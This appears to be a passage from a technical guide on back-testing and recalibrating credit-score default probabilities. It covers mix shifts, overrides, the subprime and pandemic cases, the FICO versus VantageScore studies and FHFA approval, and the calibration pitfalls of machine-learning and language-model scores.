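Small samples also inflate the PSI. Even if the population has not changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly (number of bands − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the two sample sizes. With ten bands and 200 applicants in each sample, that is 0.09. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, 2023) compares the PSI with two recently proposed alternatives and adds two new techniques. For a calibration problem, redoing the forecast matters more than choosing a better index.

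The new forecast separates a shift in mix from a calibration miss. Suppose the bank planned for 150 bad accounts per 10,000, the actual mix implies 204, and 250 go bad. The change in mix explains 54 of the extra 100, and PDs that are too low explain the other 46. In the original five-band portfolio, the expected 150 already came from the scores of the accounts in the test, so a shift between bands can't explain any of the 35 extra bad accounts.

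### When weaker borrowers answer the mail

The OCC's example of mail solicitations is the clearest case of a mix problem. Each score range performed as forecast, but too many weak borrowers accepted. To plan such a mailing, a bank estimates how many people in each score range will accept, because that determines the expected loss ratio for the whole group.

Suppose a bank mails 100,000 offers to each of three score groups:

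| PD | Forecast accounts | Forecast bads | Actual accounts | Actual bads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2% | 1,500 | 30 | 1,500 | 30 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 3,000 | 150 |
| All | 4,500 | 100 (2.2%) | 5,500 | 190 (3.5%) |

All three PDs are exactly right, so raising them would be a mistake. The bank wrongly forecast who would accept the offer. It can see this within weeks, long before any account goes bad, which is why the OCC wanted banks to test solicitations or monitor responses early. The bank can then stop mailing the weakest group or change the offer.

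Adverse selection can also occur within a score group. People with a given score who accept an expensive card may include many whom other lenders have just turned down. If the score doesn't reflect those refusals, the group's bad rate will exceed its PD, and the bank has a real calibration miss for this product.

### Lending policy and overrides

A change in lending policy affects the accounts a bank opens after it, while a recession affects old and new accounts alike. The validator can therefore compare vintages at the same age. Suppose 0.4% of the accounts opened before March were bad after six months, compared with 0.8% of those opened later. If the older accounts have not worsened since, the likely cause is something about the new lending.

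Overrides are exceptions to the scorecard, so they deserve their own test. The OCC distinguished three kinds. Policy overrides follow special rules, informational overrides rest on facts that the model lacks, such as large deposits at the bank, and intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling". It recommended tracking each kind separately, using these definitions:

- **Low-side override rate:** approvals below the cutoff, as a share of all applicants below it.
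- **High-side override rate:** refusals above the cutoff, as a share of all applicants above it.

Some banks had an analyst review applicants with scores of 190 to 210 and left this gray area out of their override figures. The OCC considered that inappropriate and wanted the banks to use 210 as the cutoff, so that an approval at 200 would count as a low-side override.

Suppose 400 accounts in the five-band portfolio are low-side overrides, with 12 bads expected and 32 observed. Without them, the portfolio has 153 bads against 138 expected, and the z statistic falls from 2.91 to 1.30, which is no longer significant. The sensible response is to restrict overrides and leave the PDs unchanged. However, the validator should have planned this split before the test, because dropping whichever group performed worst will make almost any model pass.

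High-side overrides can hide a miss. If loan officers refuse the applicants who look worst despite good scores, the default rate on the remaining accounts may match the PDs even though those PDs are too low for applicants in general. The miss will appear when the bank automates its approvals and officers no longer review the files.

### The economy and the ranking

If the bank's auto loans, cards and mortgages all worsen in the same months, and other lenders report the same, the economy is the likely cause. Experian's *Validating Consumer Credit Scores in a Time of Extreme Uncertainty* recommends baseline validations on pre-shock data, including one with a shortened outcome window of 6 to 12 months. The baseline would show whether the scorecard had already deteriorated before the shock. The shorter window makes later comparisons quicker.

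For the five-band portfolio, the economy remains a plausible explanation, because a mildly bad year could produce 185 bad accounts even if the long-run PDs were right. There is no sign of weaker ranking, since the bad rate rises steadily from band to band and the calibration slope of 0.95 is not statistically different from 1. A new scorecard would therefore be an expensive way to correct the overall level of the PDs.

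### The four responses in the 1997 bulletin

Which of the bulletin's four responses is defensible depends on how well the bank has identified the cause.

Moving the cutoff is the easiest response for a bank that uses the score only to approve or decline applicants. To bring the bad rate in the five-band portfolio back to 1.5%, the bank would have to decline all of band 5 and about half of band 4, or roughly 590 of the 10,000 accounts. But the PDs of the remaining accounts would average 1.17%, which is still too low for setting prices or reserves.

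A bank can narrow its market by tightening terms for particular groups, for example by lowering the loan-to-value limit or requiring more collateral. This is defensible when the bank can identify which borrowers are causing the miss, such as the customers of one car dealer. The OCC regarded it as a long-term change of strategy that had limited use as a short-term fix.

Replacing the model is right when it no longer separates good accounts from bad ones. The OCC warned that a new model may take 12 to 24 months to develop and validate, so the bank needs an interim measure. If each bad account costs $3,000, the 35 extra bad accounts cost $105,000 a year. That loss alone would justify a new scorecard only if the portfolio were much larger.

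Waiting is defensible if there is good evidence that the shift is small and will soon pass. But a permanent shift looks the same at first, and the bank makes more poor loans the longer it waits. A bank that waits should write down the date of the next test and the result that would end the wait.

The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance adds recalibration to these options. An overlay can correct the PDs while the bank looks for the cause.

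### Three ways to recalibrate

The simplest method adds the same amount to every account's log odds of going bad:

new log odds = old log odds + a

For the five-band portfolio, a is about 0.218. On a scale where 20 points double the odds, that equals 0.218 × 20 / ln 2, or about 6 points. Multiplying each PD by 185/150 would give nearly the same result here, but it fails for very risky accounts, since a PD of 85% would become 105%.

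Platt scaling, a method from machine learning, also changes the slope. It replaces the old log odds with the fitted values from the calibration regression, a + b × old log odds, where a = 0.01 and b = 0.95 for the five bands. A flatter odds line, such as line C on the OCC's old chart, requires this correction.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the bad rate does not fall as predicted risk rises, and it merges groups in the same way as the CORP diagram. If two groups of equal size have bad rates of 3% and 2.5%, and the second has the higher predicted risk, both get a PD of 2.75%. The method can fit any curve that never falls, but it gives merged borrowers the same PD and so loses the ranking among them.

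Here are the bad accounts that each method predicts:

| Band | Observed | Original PDs | Shift only | Shift and slope | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 20 | 24.8 | 26.9 | 24 |
| 2 | 41 | 30 | 37.2 | 38.8 | 41 |
| 3 | 52 | 40 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 52 |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 49.1 | 47.0 | 47 |
| 5 | 21 | 20 | 24.3 | 22.5 | 21 |
| All | 185 | 150 | 185 | 185 | 185 |

After the shift, the model still underpredicts in bands 2 and 3 and now overpredicts slightly in bands 1, 4 and 5. Chance could easily produce any of these differences. Isotonic regression seems to fit perfectly only because the observed rates were already in order, so it copied both the rates and their noise. Band 5 has only 200 accounts, so it could easily have 15 bads or 28 in another year.

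The methods need different amounts of data. A shift depends only on the total number of bad accounts, and its 95% margin of error is roughly 2 divided by the square root of that number. With 185 bad accounts the margin is 0.15, so the true correction could be from 2 to 11 points. With 25 bad accounts the margin is 0.4, which is larger than the correction. A slope needs many bad accounts among both safe and risky borrowers. Isotonic regression needs enough of them at every level of risk, which usually means a large portfolio.

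If the bank recalibrates the five-band portfolio at all, the shift is the best choice. The slope adds a parameter without noticeably improving the fit, and isotonic regression adds several parameters.

### Running the old and new versions side by side

All three methods match the total in the sample the bank used to fit them, so the bank still needs to run the old and new versions in parallel, as the rescinded 2011 guidance called for.

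Suppose next year's 10,000 accounts have the same mix. The old PDs predict 150 defaults and the new ones 185. A natural test is to prefer the version that made the actual number more likely, with the break-even point at about 167. If 160 accounts default, the old PDs did better, and the bank has probably recalibrated to noise. If defaults are independent, this test would pick the right version about 11 times in 12.

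Clustering of defaults makes a one-year parallel run a much weaker test of the two versions. With the asset correlation of 0.04 from the previous section, the number of bads varies from year to year with a standard deviation of about 80, more than twice the gap between the two forecasts. The run therefore shows which version suited that year's economy, but very little about which is right in the long run.

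A replacement model needs a broader comparison, because it changes the order of the borrowers. In a white paper, FICO (2021) compares its newer scores with earlier versions on ranking statistics, score distribution and the odds at each score. It also uses "swap sets", the applicants whom one version would approve and the other decline. If the applicants swapped in go bad less often than those swapped out, the bank would have fewer bad loans with the new model at the same approval rate. A pure shift has no swap set unless the bank changes its approval rate.

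### The risk of recalibrating to a passing shock

A bank that recalibrates after a bad year may carry that year's conditions into a good one. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, measured how costly this can be. They took US mortgages that lenders made between 2004 and 2016, fitted a separate logistic regression to each year's loans, and used it to predict defaults in every other year. A default meant 90 days past due or worse within 24 months. For loans to buy a home, the errors were:

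| Year used to fit the model | Year predicted | Error in predicted defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | −37% |
| 2007 | 2006 | +47% |
| 2007 | 2015 | +363% |
| 2015 | 2007 | −84% |
| 2012 | 2013 to 2016 | between −20% and +5% |

The 2012 model did well because conditions changed little afterwards. Accurate economic forecasts would have improved the other models' predictions but not fully corrected them. When the researchers gave the 2006 model the actual later path of unemployment, house prices and mortgage rates, it still underpredicted defaults on the 2007 loans by 12%.

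They also found that fitting a logistic regression to a mix of good and bad years generally made the model more stable. When recalibrating, a bank can likewise estimate the shift from several years of outcomes. If it has only one unusual year, it can use an overlay with an expiry date, so that someone must later decide whether the correction is still needed.

### Subprime mortgage models before 2008

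The years before the financial crisis show the opposite risk, that a bank treats a lasting change as temporary. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied US subprime mortgages that lenders had securitized (sold on to investors). They fitted a logistic regression to about 268,000 loans from 1997 to 2000, using the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and whether the borrower had documented their income and assets. They then used the model, unchanged, to predict defaults within 24 months on later loans.

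| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Actual / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 1.3 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 1.5 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 1.7 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 2.3 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 3.3 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 4.3 |

Between 2001 and 2003, the actual default rate fell but calibration got worse, so a lender that watched only its default rate would have seen an improvement. The average credit score also rose, from 611 to 637, which made the applicant mix look safer.

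The researchers blame a change in lending practice. A lender that keeps a loan has reason to find out whether the borrower's job is secure or the appraisal is inflated. Investors can't verify such "soft" information and won't pay for it, so a lender that plans to sell the loan has little reason to collect it. The share of subprime loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Over the same period, the share of the variation in interest rates explained by credit scores and loan-to-value ratios rose from 3% to 50%. In the published version of the paper, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) add that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors.

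Two further results support this explanation. For loans made in 1999 and 2000, before securitization became so common, a similar model for borrowers with little documentation predicted defaults with an average error of about one percentage point. Soft information matters most for these borrowers, and from 2003 on, the errors were larger for them than for borrowers with full documentation.

Falling house prices explain part of the later errors but not the earlier ones, because the 24 months for loans from 2004 or earlier ended before prices fell nationally. Kiefer and Mayock object that models also failed after 2008, when this kind of securitization had almost disappeared. Models can therefore fail without securitization, but it could still have caused the failures before 2008.

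Regular refitting would have only partly corrected the error. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model with all loans up to the previous year, the error for 2006 fell from 25.5 percentage points to 15.1, but the model still missed nearly half of the actual defaults. By the time a lender sees two years of outcomes, its lending may have changed again, so a miss that grows with each vintage is a reason to examine how the lender approves loans.

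### Credit scores during and after pandemic relief

The pandemic changed credit scores and default rates in ways that had little to do with borrowers' underlying habits. From 2020, lenders let many borrowers postpone payments, and the government sent money to households. FICO (2021) said in a presentation at an auto lending conference that its score ignored reported forbearance and deferrals. The average score rose from 706 in April 2019 to 716 in April 2021, and the odds of repayment at a given score also improved.

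A bank that recalibrated to those odds would soon have needed to recalibrate again. In an undated post on what its clients call "FICO drift", FICO reports that the odds at each score peaked in the first years of the pandemic and then moved back towards their earlier level as the relief ended. The score ranked borrowers well throughout. FICO advises lenders to check the calibration of their own underwriting models when such shifts occur.

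Higher scores also changed who was in each band. Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, compared actual delinquency on auto loans in the third quarter of 2023 with what it would have been if every borrower had kept their score from the end of 2019. The rates are shares of balances at least 30 days past due:

| Score group | Actual share of balances | Actual delinquency | Share with 2019 scores | Delinquency with 2019 scores |
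|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime (below 620) | 16.9% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 10.4% |
| Near prime (620 to 719) | 28.5% | 2.6% | 31.6% | 2.5% |
| Prime (720 and above) | 54.6% | 0.3% | 44.4% | 0.4% |
| All | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 3.5% |

Many of the better subprime borrowers had moved into higher score bands, so those who remained were riskier on average. In the OCC's solicitations, the bands performed as forecast but the total did not. Here the regrouping raises the subprime rate by almost half and leaves the total unchanged. The comparison probably overstates the pandemic's effect, because even in normal times a score from 2019 would separate borrowers in 2023 less well than a recent one.

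Some of those who moved up turned out to be riskier than their new scores implied. *The Role of Credit Scores*, a 2023 essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, looked at people whose scores had recently risen above 600 and found that their later card delinquency exceeded the overall rate by a wider margin than before the pandemic. A TransUnion study, reported in *Pandemic boost to consumer credit is quickly turning sour for some borrowers*, found that some borrowers whose scores had risen missed payments like people who had scored 25 points lower before the pandemic. If a 40-point drop doubles the odds of going bad, these borrowers' odds were about 54% higher than their scores implied.

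Student loans delayed the last part of the adjustment until 2025. Borrowers had to resume payments in October 2023, but missed payments did not appear on credit reports until early 2025. According to the New York Fed's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026), about 3.6 million borrowers defaulted between October 2025 and March 2026. Their average score had fallen from 567 in the third quarter of 2024 to 476 at the end of 2025. But PYMNTS's *Borrower Credit Scores Plunge Following Student Loan Delinquencies* (2025) cites a VantageScore analysis in which 32% of the borrowers expected to fall behind had prime scores or better.

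Between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, the rate at which student debt became seriously delinquent jumped from 0.70% to 16.19%, while the rates for cards and auto loans barely changed, according to New York Fed figures. Among new student loan defaulters with a credit card, 56% were behind on at least one card. But student borrowers in default or delinquency owed only 2.7% of auto debt and 2% of card debt. A bank that responded to a miss among these customers by raising every PD would have made its calibration worse for nearly all of its other borrowers.

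## Validating purchased scores and machine-learning scores

A bank can back-test a score without knowing its formula, because the test needs only the score at application and what the borrower did afterwards. A vendor's secrecy limits the rest of validation more, because the bank can't review the weight of each variable or how the vendor treated rejected applicants. The bank also may not know whether its own customers were in the development sample, which is quite possible for a national score built on credit bureau files. A test on accounts from the development period could therefore be partly in-sample, so the bank should ask for the dates of the development data and test on accounts scored after that period.

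### Vendor models in the 2011 and 2026 guidance

Both texts apply the same principles to purchased models as to models a bank builds itself, but the 2011 text set stricter standards for what the bank should get from the vendor.

| Subject | 2011 guidance (rescinded) | 2026 guidance (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's evidence | The bank requires development evidence, test results and a statement of limitations | The bank develops an understanding of design, development data and performance |
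| Vendor's own monitoring | The bank expects it, with disclosure to clients | No mention |
| Hidden code | More reliance on benchmarking and on varying the inputs | Acknowledged, with no substitute named in the vendor section |
| Outcomes analysis | On the bank's own outcomes | To assess whether the model is accurate, fit for purpose and reliable |
| Customization | Documented and justified | Documented, justified and evaluated |
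| Loss of the vendor | A contingency plan | No mention |

For calibration, the important change is that the current guidance omits the phrase "using the bank's own outcomes", which was in the 2011 guidance and the version the FDIC adopted in 2017. A bank could now argue that the vendor's national results are enough, but this argument is weak because those results would not reveal that the score performs differently at that bank. In the FDIC's old example, a score has 19 good accounts per bad one nationally but three at a particular bank.

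In the 2026 text, the Federal Reserve adds that outcomes analysis can support an overlay or adjustment to a vendor model's output. A bank can change the PD it attaches to a bureau score even though it can't change the score itself.

### Testing a bureau score on the bank's own loans

The bank needs archived scores from the date of each application, which the bureaus can supply. Experian's *How to validate your scores and models with automation* describes a service in which the lender uploads its application file and chooses the outcome window and the definition of bad. Experian returns a file with the outcomes flagged and a summary report. The bank should do its own calculations from the file, because the statistic Experian advertises, Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S), measures only ranking.

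An online textbook chapter by Nguyen, in *Selling a Credit Score*, predicts that examiners will flag a bank that skips such a test and relies on the vendor's marketing. Under the 2026 guidance that is no longer a safe prediction, but the test is still worth doing, particularly when a bank changes scores. Suppose a bank has 10,000 old loans scored by both its current score and a new one. Its PD table, fitted to the current score, gives 4%, 2% and 1% for three bands:

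| Band | PD in the table | Loans, current score | Bads, current score | Loans, new score | Bads, new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 660–699 | 4% | 3,000 | 120 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 700–739 | 2% | 4,000 | 80 | 4,000 | 90 |
| 740 and above | 1% | 3,000 | 30 | 4,000 | 40 |
| All | | 10,000 | 230 | 10,000 | 230 |

The new score ranks better, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 across these bands, compared with 0.28 for the current score. The coefficient is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. But if the bank keeps its old PD table, it will forecast 80 + 80 + 40 = 200 bads on the new score and get 230, so its loss forecast will be worse than it was with the current score. The remedy is to fit a new table to the new score and back-test it on later loans.

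The bank's history also contains only applicants who met the old score's cutoff, so it includes people with low new scores only if their old scores were high enough. These borrowers are probably safer than future applicants with the same new scores, so the new table will understate the PDs in the lowest bands.

### What FICO and VantageScore publish

Both companies publish validation studies, and nearly all of the headline results concern ranking. VantageScore's *Did you know how lenders test the performance of credit scoring models* calls the ability to rank order "the measure of a good credit score model". That is a fair standard for a product sold without a PD, since there is no forecast default rate to compare with the actual rate, but it leaves calibration to the lender.

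The recent studies concern three mortgage scores. Mortgage lenders have used Classic FICO for decades. FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 are newer and use trended data, which show how a borrower's balances have changed over time.

VantageScore (2025) published an analysis of 45 million of its scores on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, bought between 2013 and 2023, and reported that VantageScore 4.0 predicted default substantially better than Classic FICO. The day before, FICO (2025) had released a white paper in which its own data scientists found that FICO 10T far outperformed VantageScore 4.0. VantageScore's *Head-to-Head Comparison* reports that VantageScore 4.0 identified up to 13% more defaults than Classic FICO and had a "predictive lift" of up to 3.8%. These are different measures, and the larger figure is more useful for marketing.

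The actuarial firm Milliman then compared the two newer scores. *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (Glowacki and Huff, 2026) used six snapshots of credit bureau data. *Analysis of FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 predictive power* (Glowacki, Huff and Nunez-Magana, 2026) repeated the comparison on 46 million Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mortgages. FICO commissioned both analyses. A third Milliman article, *Cracking the tape* (2026), lists no sponsor. It is the most useful of the three for calibration because it reports default rates by score band.

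| Study | Who paid | Loans | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore, July 2025 | VantageScore | 45 million scores, 2013–2023 | VantageScore 4.0 beats Classic FICO |
| FICO, July 2025 | FICO | Mortgage originations | FICO 10T beats VantageScore 4.0 |
| Glowacki and Huff, May 2026 | FICO | Nearly 20 million bureau records | FICO 10T ranks best on every measure |
| Glowacki and colleagues, July 2026 | FICO | 46 million, 2013–2025 | FICO 10T beats VantageScore 4.0 on all three measures |
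| Milliman, August 2026 | None named | 46 million, 2013–2023 | Both rank well; FICO 10T needs calibration before use in existing models |

In every study with a known sponsor, the sponsor's score performed better. The results may still be right, and anyone can now check the July 2026 study because the loan data are public. FICO's *The GSE Data Is Public* reports that FICO 10T's advantage on the K-S statistic is about 5% without the pandemic years and over 6% with them. Reporting both figures partly answers VantageScore's *Milliman Misleads*, which accused Milliman of leaving the pandemic out of its earlier work to make FICO 10T look better.

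The outcome window also affects these comparisons. FICO's *Analyzing the GSE Historical Data* criticizes analysts who count a loan as bad if it ever defaulted, since a 2013 loan has had up to 12 years to default and a 2023 loan only two. It recommends the design Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac specified, which counts a loan as bad if it becomes 90 or more days past due within 24 months.

FICO also points out that the two companies generally bought only loans with a Classic FICO score of at least 620, which it estimates can reduce the measured performance of Classic FICO by as much as 15% in a comparison. FICO has an interest in making this argument, but the logic is sound and applies to calibration too. In Milliman's data, 9.37% of loans with a FICO 10T score below 620 defaulted, as did 8.62% of those with a VantageScore below 620. Almost all of these borrowers had passed the Classic FICO cutoff,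 so both rates are probably too low for typical applicants with such scores.

Milliman counted a loan as defaulted if it fell 90 days behind within two years or received a modification before that. Default rates at the same score were much lower once Milliman removed loans that the pandemic had directly affected. For both scores, the odds of default at a given score therefore changed with conditions, and a bank that took its PDs from the full sample would overstate risk in normal years.

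Some vendors publish levels of risk for their scores. Experian's *Intelliscore Plus performance table* (2024), for a score that rates businesses, gives the bad rate and the odds in each score range. It defines a bad account as one that is more than 90 days beyond terms or bankrupt. A bank can test its own default rates directly against such a table.

### How the housing regulator assessed the scores

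The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, has the most formal process in the United States for approving a credit score. Its rule, *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (eCFR, 2019), requires tests of accuracy, reliability and integrity. The rule defines a score as accurate if it reflects a borrower's propensity to repay in a way that lets the user rank borrowers by risk. A score is reliable if it stays accurate through the economic cycle, and the tests must show this for at least two points in the cycle. Because these definitions concern ranking, a score could pass the accuracy and reliability tests even if the default rate at every score doubled between the two points.

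The applicant pays a fee intended to cover the direct costs of this assessment, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, or an independent party they choose or approve, run the tests. This is better than a study the vendor commissions. The two companies then make a business assessment, which covers the effect on their own systems and loan pricing. It could also cover calibration, though the rule doesn't mention it.

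Developers submitted five models. According to the FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA's Analysis of Credit Score Models Was Consistent with Applicable Requirements* (2024), Fannie Mae submitted its recommendations in December 2021 and Freddie Mac in January 2022. In October 2022, FHFA told them to approve FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. The inspector general found that the agency had done the analysis its rule required, but had not explicitly concluded in its record that the approved models were consistent with safe and sound operation. The two companies had also not told the agency which models passed the business assessment.

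The published version of that report blacks out the recommendations. The Housing Policy Council, a trade group, made them public in February 2026 when it released documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. National Mortgage News' *Calls to rethink FHFA credit changes grow with FOIA reveals* reports that both companies had recommended only FICO 10T and that the agency overruled them to add VantageScore 4.0. FICO said its score had won the competition, and VantageScore called that a misrepresentation.

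FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026) states that both models exceeded the required thresholds for accuracy, reliability and integrity. This is compatible with the companies' advice, since a model can pass the first assessment and still not be worth the cost of adopting. Lenders' trade groups asked for the analysis behind the recommendations in a joint letter, NAFCU's *Data Transparency/Publication*, but the analysis remains almost entirely redacted, so outsiders can't see whether anyone compared default rates at the same score.

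### Adoption and the single pricing grid

VantageScore 4.0 is now in wide use, unlike FICO 10T. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac opened VantageScore 4.0 to all approved lenders in September 2026, after a pilot with 50 lenders. That month, 37% of conventional loan applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included a VantageScore 4.0, according to *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026). Some of those applications probably also carried a Classic FICO score, so the figure doesn't show how many loans lenders priced on the new score.

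FHFA's targets for FICO 10T are pilot deliveries in December 2027 and general use in September 2028 (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept both newer scores from January 1, 2027.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge fees that depend on the borrower's credit score, so the pricing of these loans depends on how the scores are calibrated. Until the autumn of 2026, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee, a crude recalibration that shifted every score by the same amount. For loans settled or issued since October 1, the same grid applies to both scores with no deduction. Bill Pulte, director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, said that the change followed feedback from lenders and consumers and that having two grids made no sense.

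Two grids do make sense if the same number means different odds on the two scores. VantageScore itself had argued this when it attacked Milliman for assuming a common grid. VantageScore's *Five Fatal Flaws* states that scoring models are "calibrated differently by design" and that each needs its own grid to align price with risk. The company's scores now share Classic FICO's grid. The choice of score can matter a lot, too. Milliman found that only 51.8% of loans would fall in the same pricing band under FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, although the two average scores differed by just two points. (It did not publish the equivalent figure for Classic FICO in that article.)

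Even two perfectly calibrated scores would cause trouble if lenders could pick the more favorable one for each loan, as they now may with Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0. Take four groups of 1,000 borrowers:

| PD from score A | PD from score B | Actual bads |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 15 |
| 2% | 4% | 25 |
| 4% | 2% | 25 |
| 4% | 4% | 55 |

Suppose scores A and B each assign a 2% PD to 2,000 of the same 4,000 borrowers and 4% to the other 2,000. Each score is exactly calibrated, with 40 defaults in its 2% group and 80 in its 4% group. But if the lender always reports the lower PD, 3,000 borrowers might be labeled 2% and 1,000 labeled 4%. The buyer of the loans would then expect 100 defaults and get 120. FHFA recognized this danger in 2022, when it planned to require two scores on every loan so that lenders could not choose between them. A bank that buys loans should therefore back-test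 them separately by the score the seller used, and ask whether the seller had both.

### Why a machine-learning score can rank well and still be wrong

With a machine-learning score the bank may have all the code and still be unable to follow how the model reaches a PD, so tests on outcomes matter just as much. Several common steps in building these models distort PDs while leaving the order of borrowers alone. In the invented example below, each distortion acts on three borrowers whose true PDs are 0.2%, 1.5% and 10%, in a portfolio with a bad rate of 1.5%:

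| Model | Safe borrower | Typical borrower | Risky borrower | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct PDs | 0.2% | 1.5% | 10% | 1 |
| Trained on equal numbers of goods and bads | 11.6% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| Overfitted | 0.09% | 1.5% | 19.7% | 0.71 |
| Stopped too early | 0.45% | 1.5% | 4.8% | 1.67 |

All four models rank the three borrowers identically, so a K-S statistic or Gini coefficient would not tell them apart.

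**Reweighting and resampling.** Bad accounts are rare, so modelers often discard most of the good ones or give each bad account extra weight. The model then learns the bad rate of the altered sample. A scorecard built on a balanced sample has the same problem, but it is easier to miss in machine learning, where the adjustment may be a single software setting.

**Overfitting.** A boosted-tree model is a sequence of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. With too many trees, the model fits chance patterns in the training data, and its predicted probabilities of default (PDs) become too low for the safest borrowers and too high for the riskiest. In practice, overfitting also makes the ranking of borrowers somewhat less accurate, but this loss can be slight even when the PDs are far too extreme.

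**Early stopping.** Modelers prevent overfitting by halting the boosting sequence once results on a separate sample stop improving. Boosting begins with the same prediction for everyone, so stopping too soon leaves the PDs bunched together. Modelers who use a ranking measure to decide when to stop get no information about the level of the PDs. Log loss provides that information by penalizing a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened.

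A model with hundreds of inputs can drift in more ways than one with ten. If a bureau redefines a field or a lender changes its application form, the PDs of only some borrowers will move. Retraining can also change how raw output relates to default, so the bank should refit the mapping each time.

### Correcting the base rate

The correction for a resampled or reweighted model works on the odds of going bad:

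corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of bad in the portfolio / odds of bad in the sample)

Suppose the portfolio has 150 bad and 9,850 good accounts, and the modeler trains on all 150 bads and 150 of the goods. The odds of bad are 1 in the sample but 150/9,850, or 0.0152, in the portfolio. If the model gives a borrower a PD of 80%, the odds are 4. Multiplying by 0.0152 gives 0.061, which is a PD of 5.7%. The same correction changes a model PD of 40% to 1.0%.

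Multiplying the PD itself by the ratio of the two bad rates (1.5% to 50%) turns 80% into 2.4%, which is less than half the correct PD.

The formula is exact only if the modeler selected accounts purely by outcome and the model fits the altered sample well. Some methods add artificial bad accounts by blending real ones. The formula doesn't fully correct for these accounts, because they change the characteristics of bad borrowers as well as their number. It also restores the bad rate of the development period, which may differ from next year's. Logistic regression and boosted trees can both estimate PDs from unbalanced data, so the simplest course is often not to rebalance the sample.

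The bank can treat any model's output as a raw score and correct it by Platt scaling or isotonic regression. It then needs three sets of accounts, one to train the model, one to fit the correction and one to test the result. The form of the correction can matter as much as the choice of model. In the experiment by Sinay and colleagues, the straight line and the cubic gave quite different bad rates at the same score.

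Recalibration also affects comparisons between types of model. If a bank tests a recalibrated logistic regression against boosted trees that have not been recalibrated, the result mostly reflects the recalibration. The same problem applies to tabular foundation models, which their developers pretrain on many other tables. The bank supplies some of its accounts with known outcomes as examples, and the model predicts the rest without a conventional fitting step. If the examples contain equal numbers of good and bad accounts, the PDs are likely to need the same base-rate correction. A fair comparison gives every candidate the same training accounts and the same correction step, and tests them all on the same later loans.

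### Evidence for a language-model score

A bank that gets PDs from a large language model has to decide for itself what evidence to use to validate them, because the 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and the OCC's November framework creates no obligations. The back-test is the same as for a scorecard and needs just as many accounts, but a language model raises some additional problems.

A language model's training text may describe how the economy developed after the loans were made, and may even include public credit datasets with outcomes. A test on old loans can therefore make the model look much more accurate than it is. A convincing test uses loans made after the model's training data end, with PDs that the bank stored at the time.

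A portfolio calibration test can also miss variation between runs of the same model. Suppose 10,000 borrowers all have a true PD of 2.5%, and the model gives each of them 1% or 4% at random with equal probability. The bank expects 50 + 200 = 250 bads and gets 250, so the portfolio test passes. But the group at 1% has 125 bads instead of 50, and the group at 4% has 125 instead of 200. A bank that set interest rates from these PDs would undercharge half its customers and overcharge the other half, though all have the same risk. The bank should score a sample of applications several times and report the spread. Averaging several runs for each borrower reduces the noise but adds to the cost of scoring.

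The bank should also check that reordering or rewording the facts in the prompt doesn't change the PD. If a vendor hosts the model, the bank needs to either fix the version in its contract or run each new version in parallel with the old one, because an update can suddenly shift every PD.

The most defensible design is probably a logistic regression that is fitted to the bank's own outcomes and uses the language model's answer as one input. The regression turns the answer into a PD, and the 2026 guidance covers the regression if it covers the bank. The bank could also fit the regression without the language model's answer and compare the two versions on later loans, which would show whether the language model adds anything to an ordinary scorecard.

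## Testing calibration for separate groups of borrowers

A model can pass every calibration test on the whole portfolio and still be miscalibrated for groups within it. In the invented example below, the PDs are too high for group A and too low for group B, and the errors cancel in both score bands.

| PD | Group | Accounts | Expected bads | Observed bads | Observed bad rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
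| 2% | A | 6,000 | 120 | 105 | 1.75% |
| 2% | B | 1,000 | 20 | 35 | 3.5% |
| 6% | A | 2,000 | 120 | 100 | 5% |
| 6% | B | 1,000 | 60 | 80 | 8% |
| All | | 10,000 | 320 | 320 | 3.2% |

Group B had 44% more bads than forecast and group A had 15% fewer, but a back-test that ignores the groups would miss this because the total number of bads in each band exactly matches the forecast. This is a problem even for a lender that cares only about its losses. If group B grew to half of each band, the model would still forecast 320 bads, but the lender would get about 379.

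### Running the test

The validator compares expected and observed bads within each score band, separately for each group. Comparing only overall bad rates would mix calibration error with differences in risk that the model already predicted. Group B's bad rate is 5.75% and group A's is 2.6%, but the model forecast 4% for B and 3% for A because B has more accounts in the riskier band. The model predicted 1 percentage point of the 3.15-point gap, and the other 2.15 points are calibration error.

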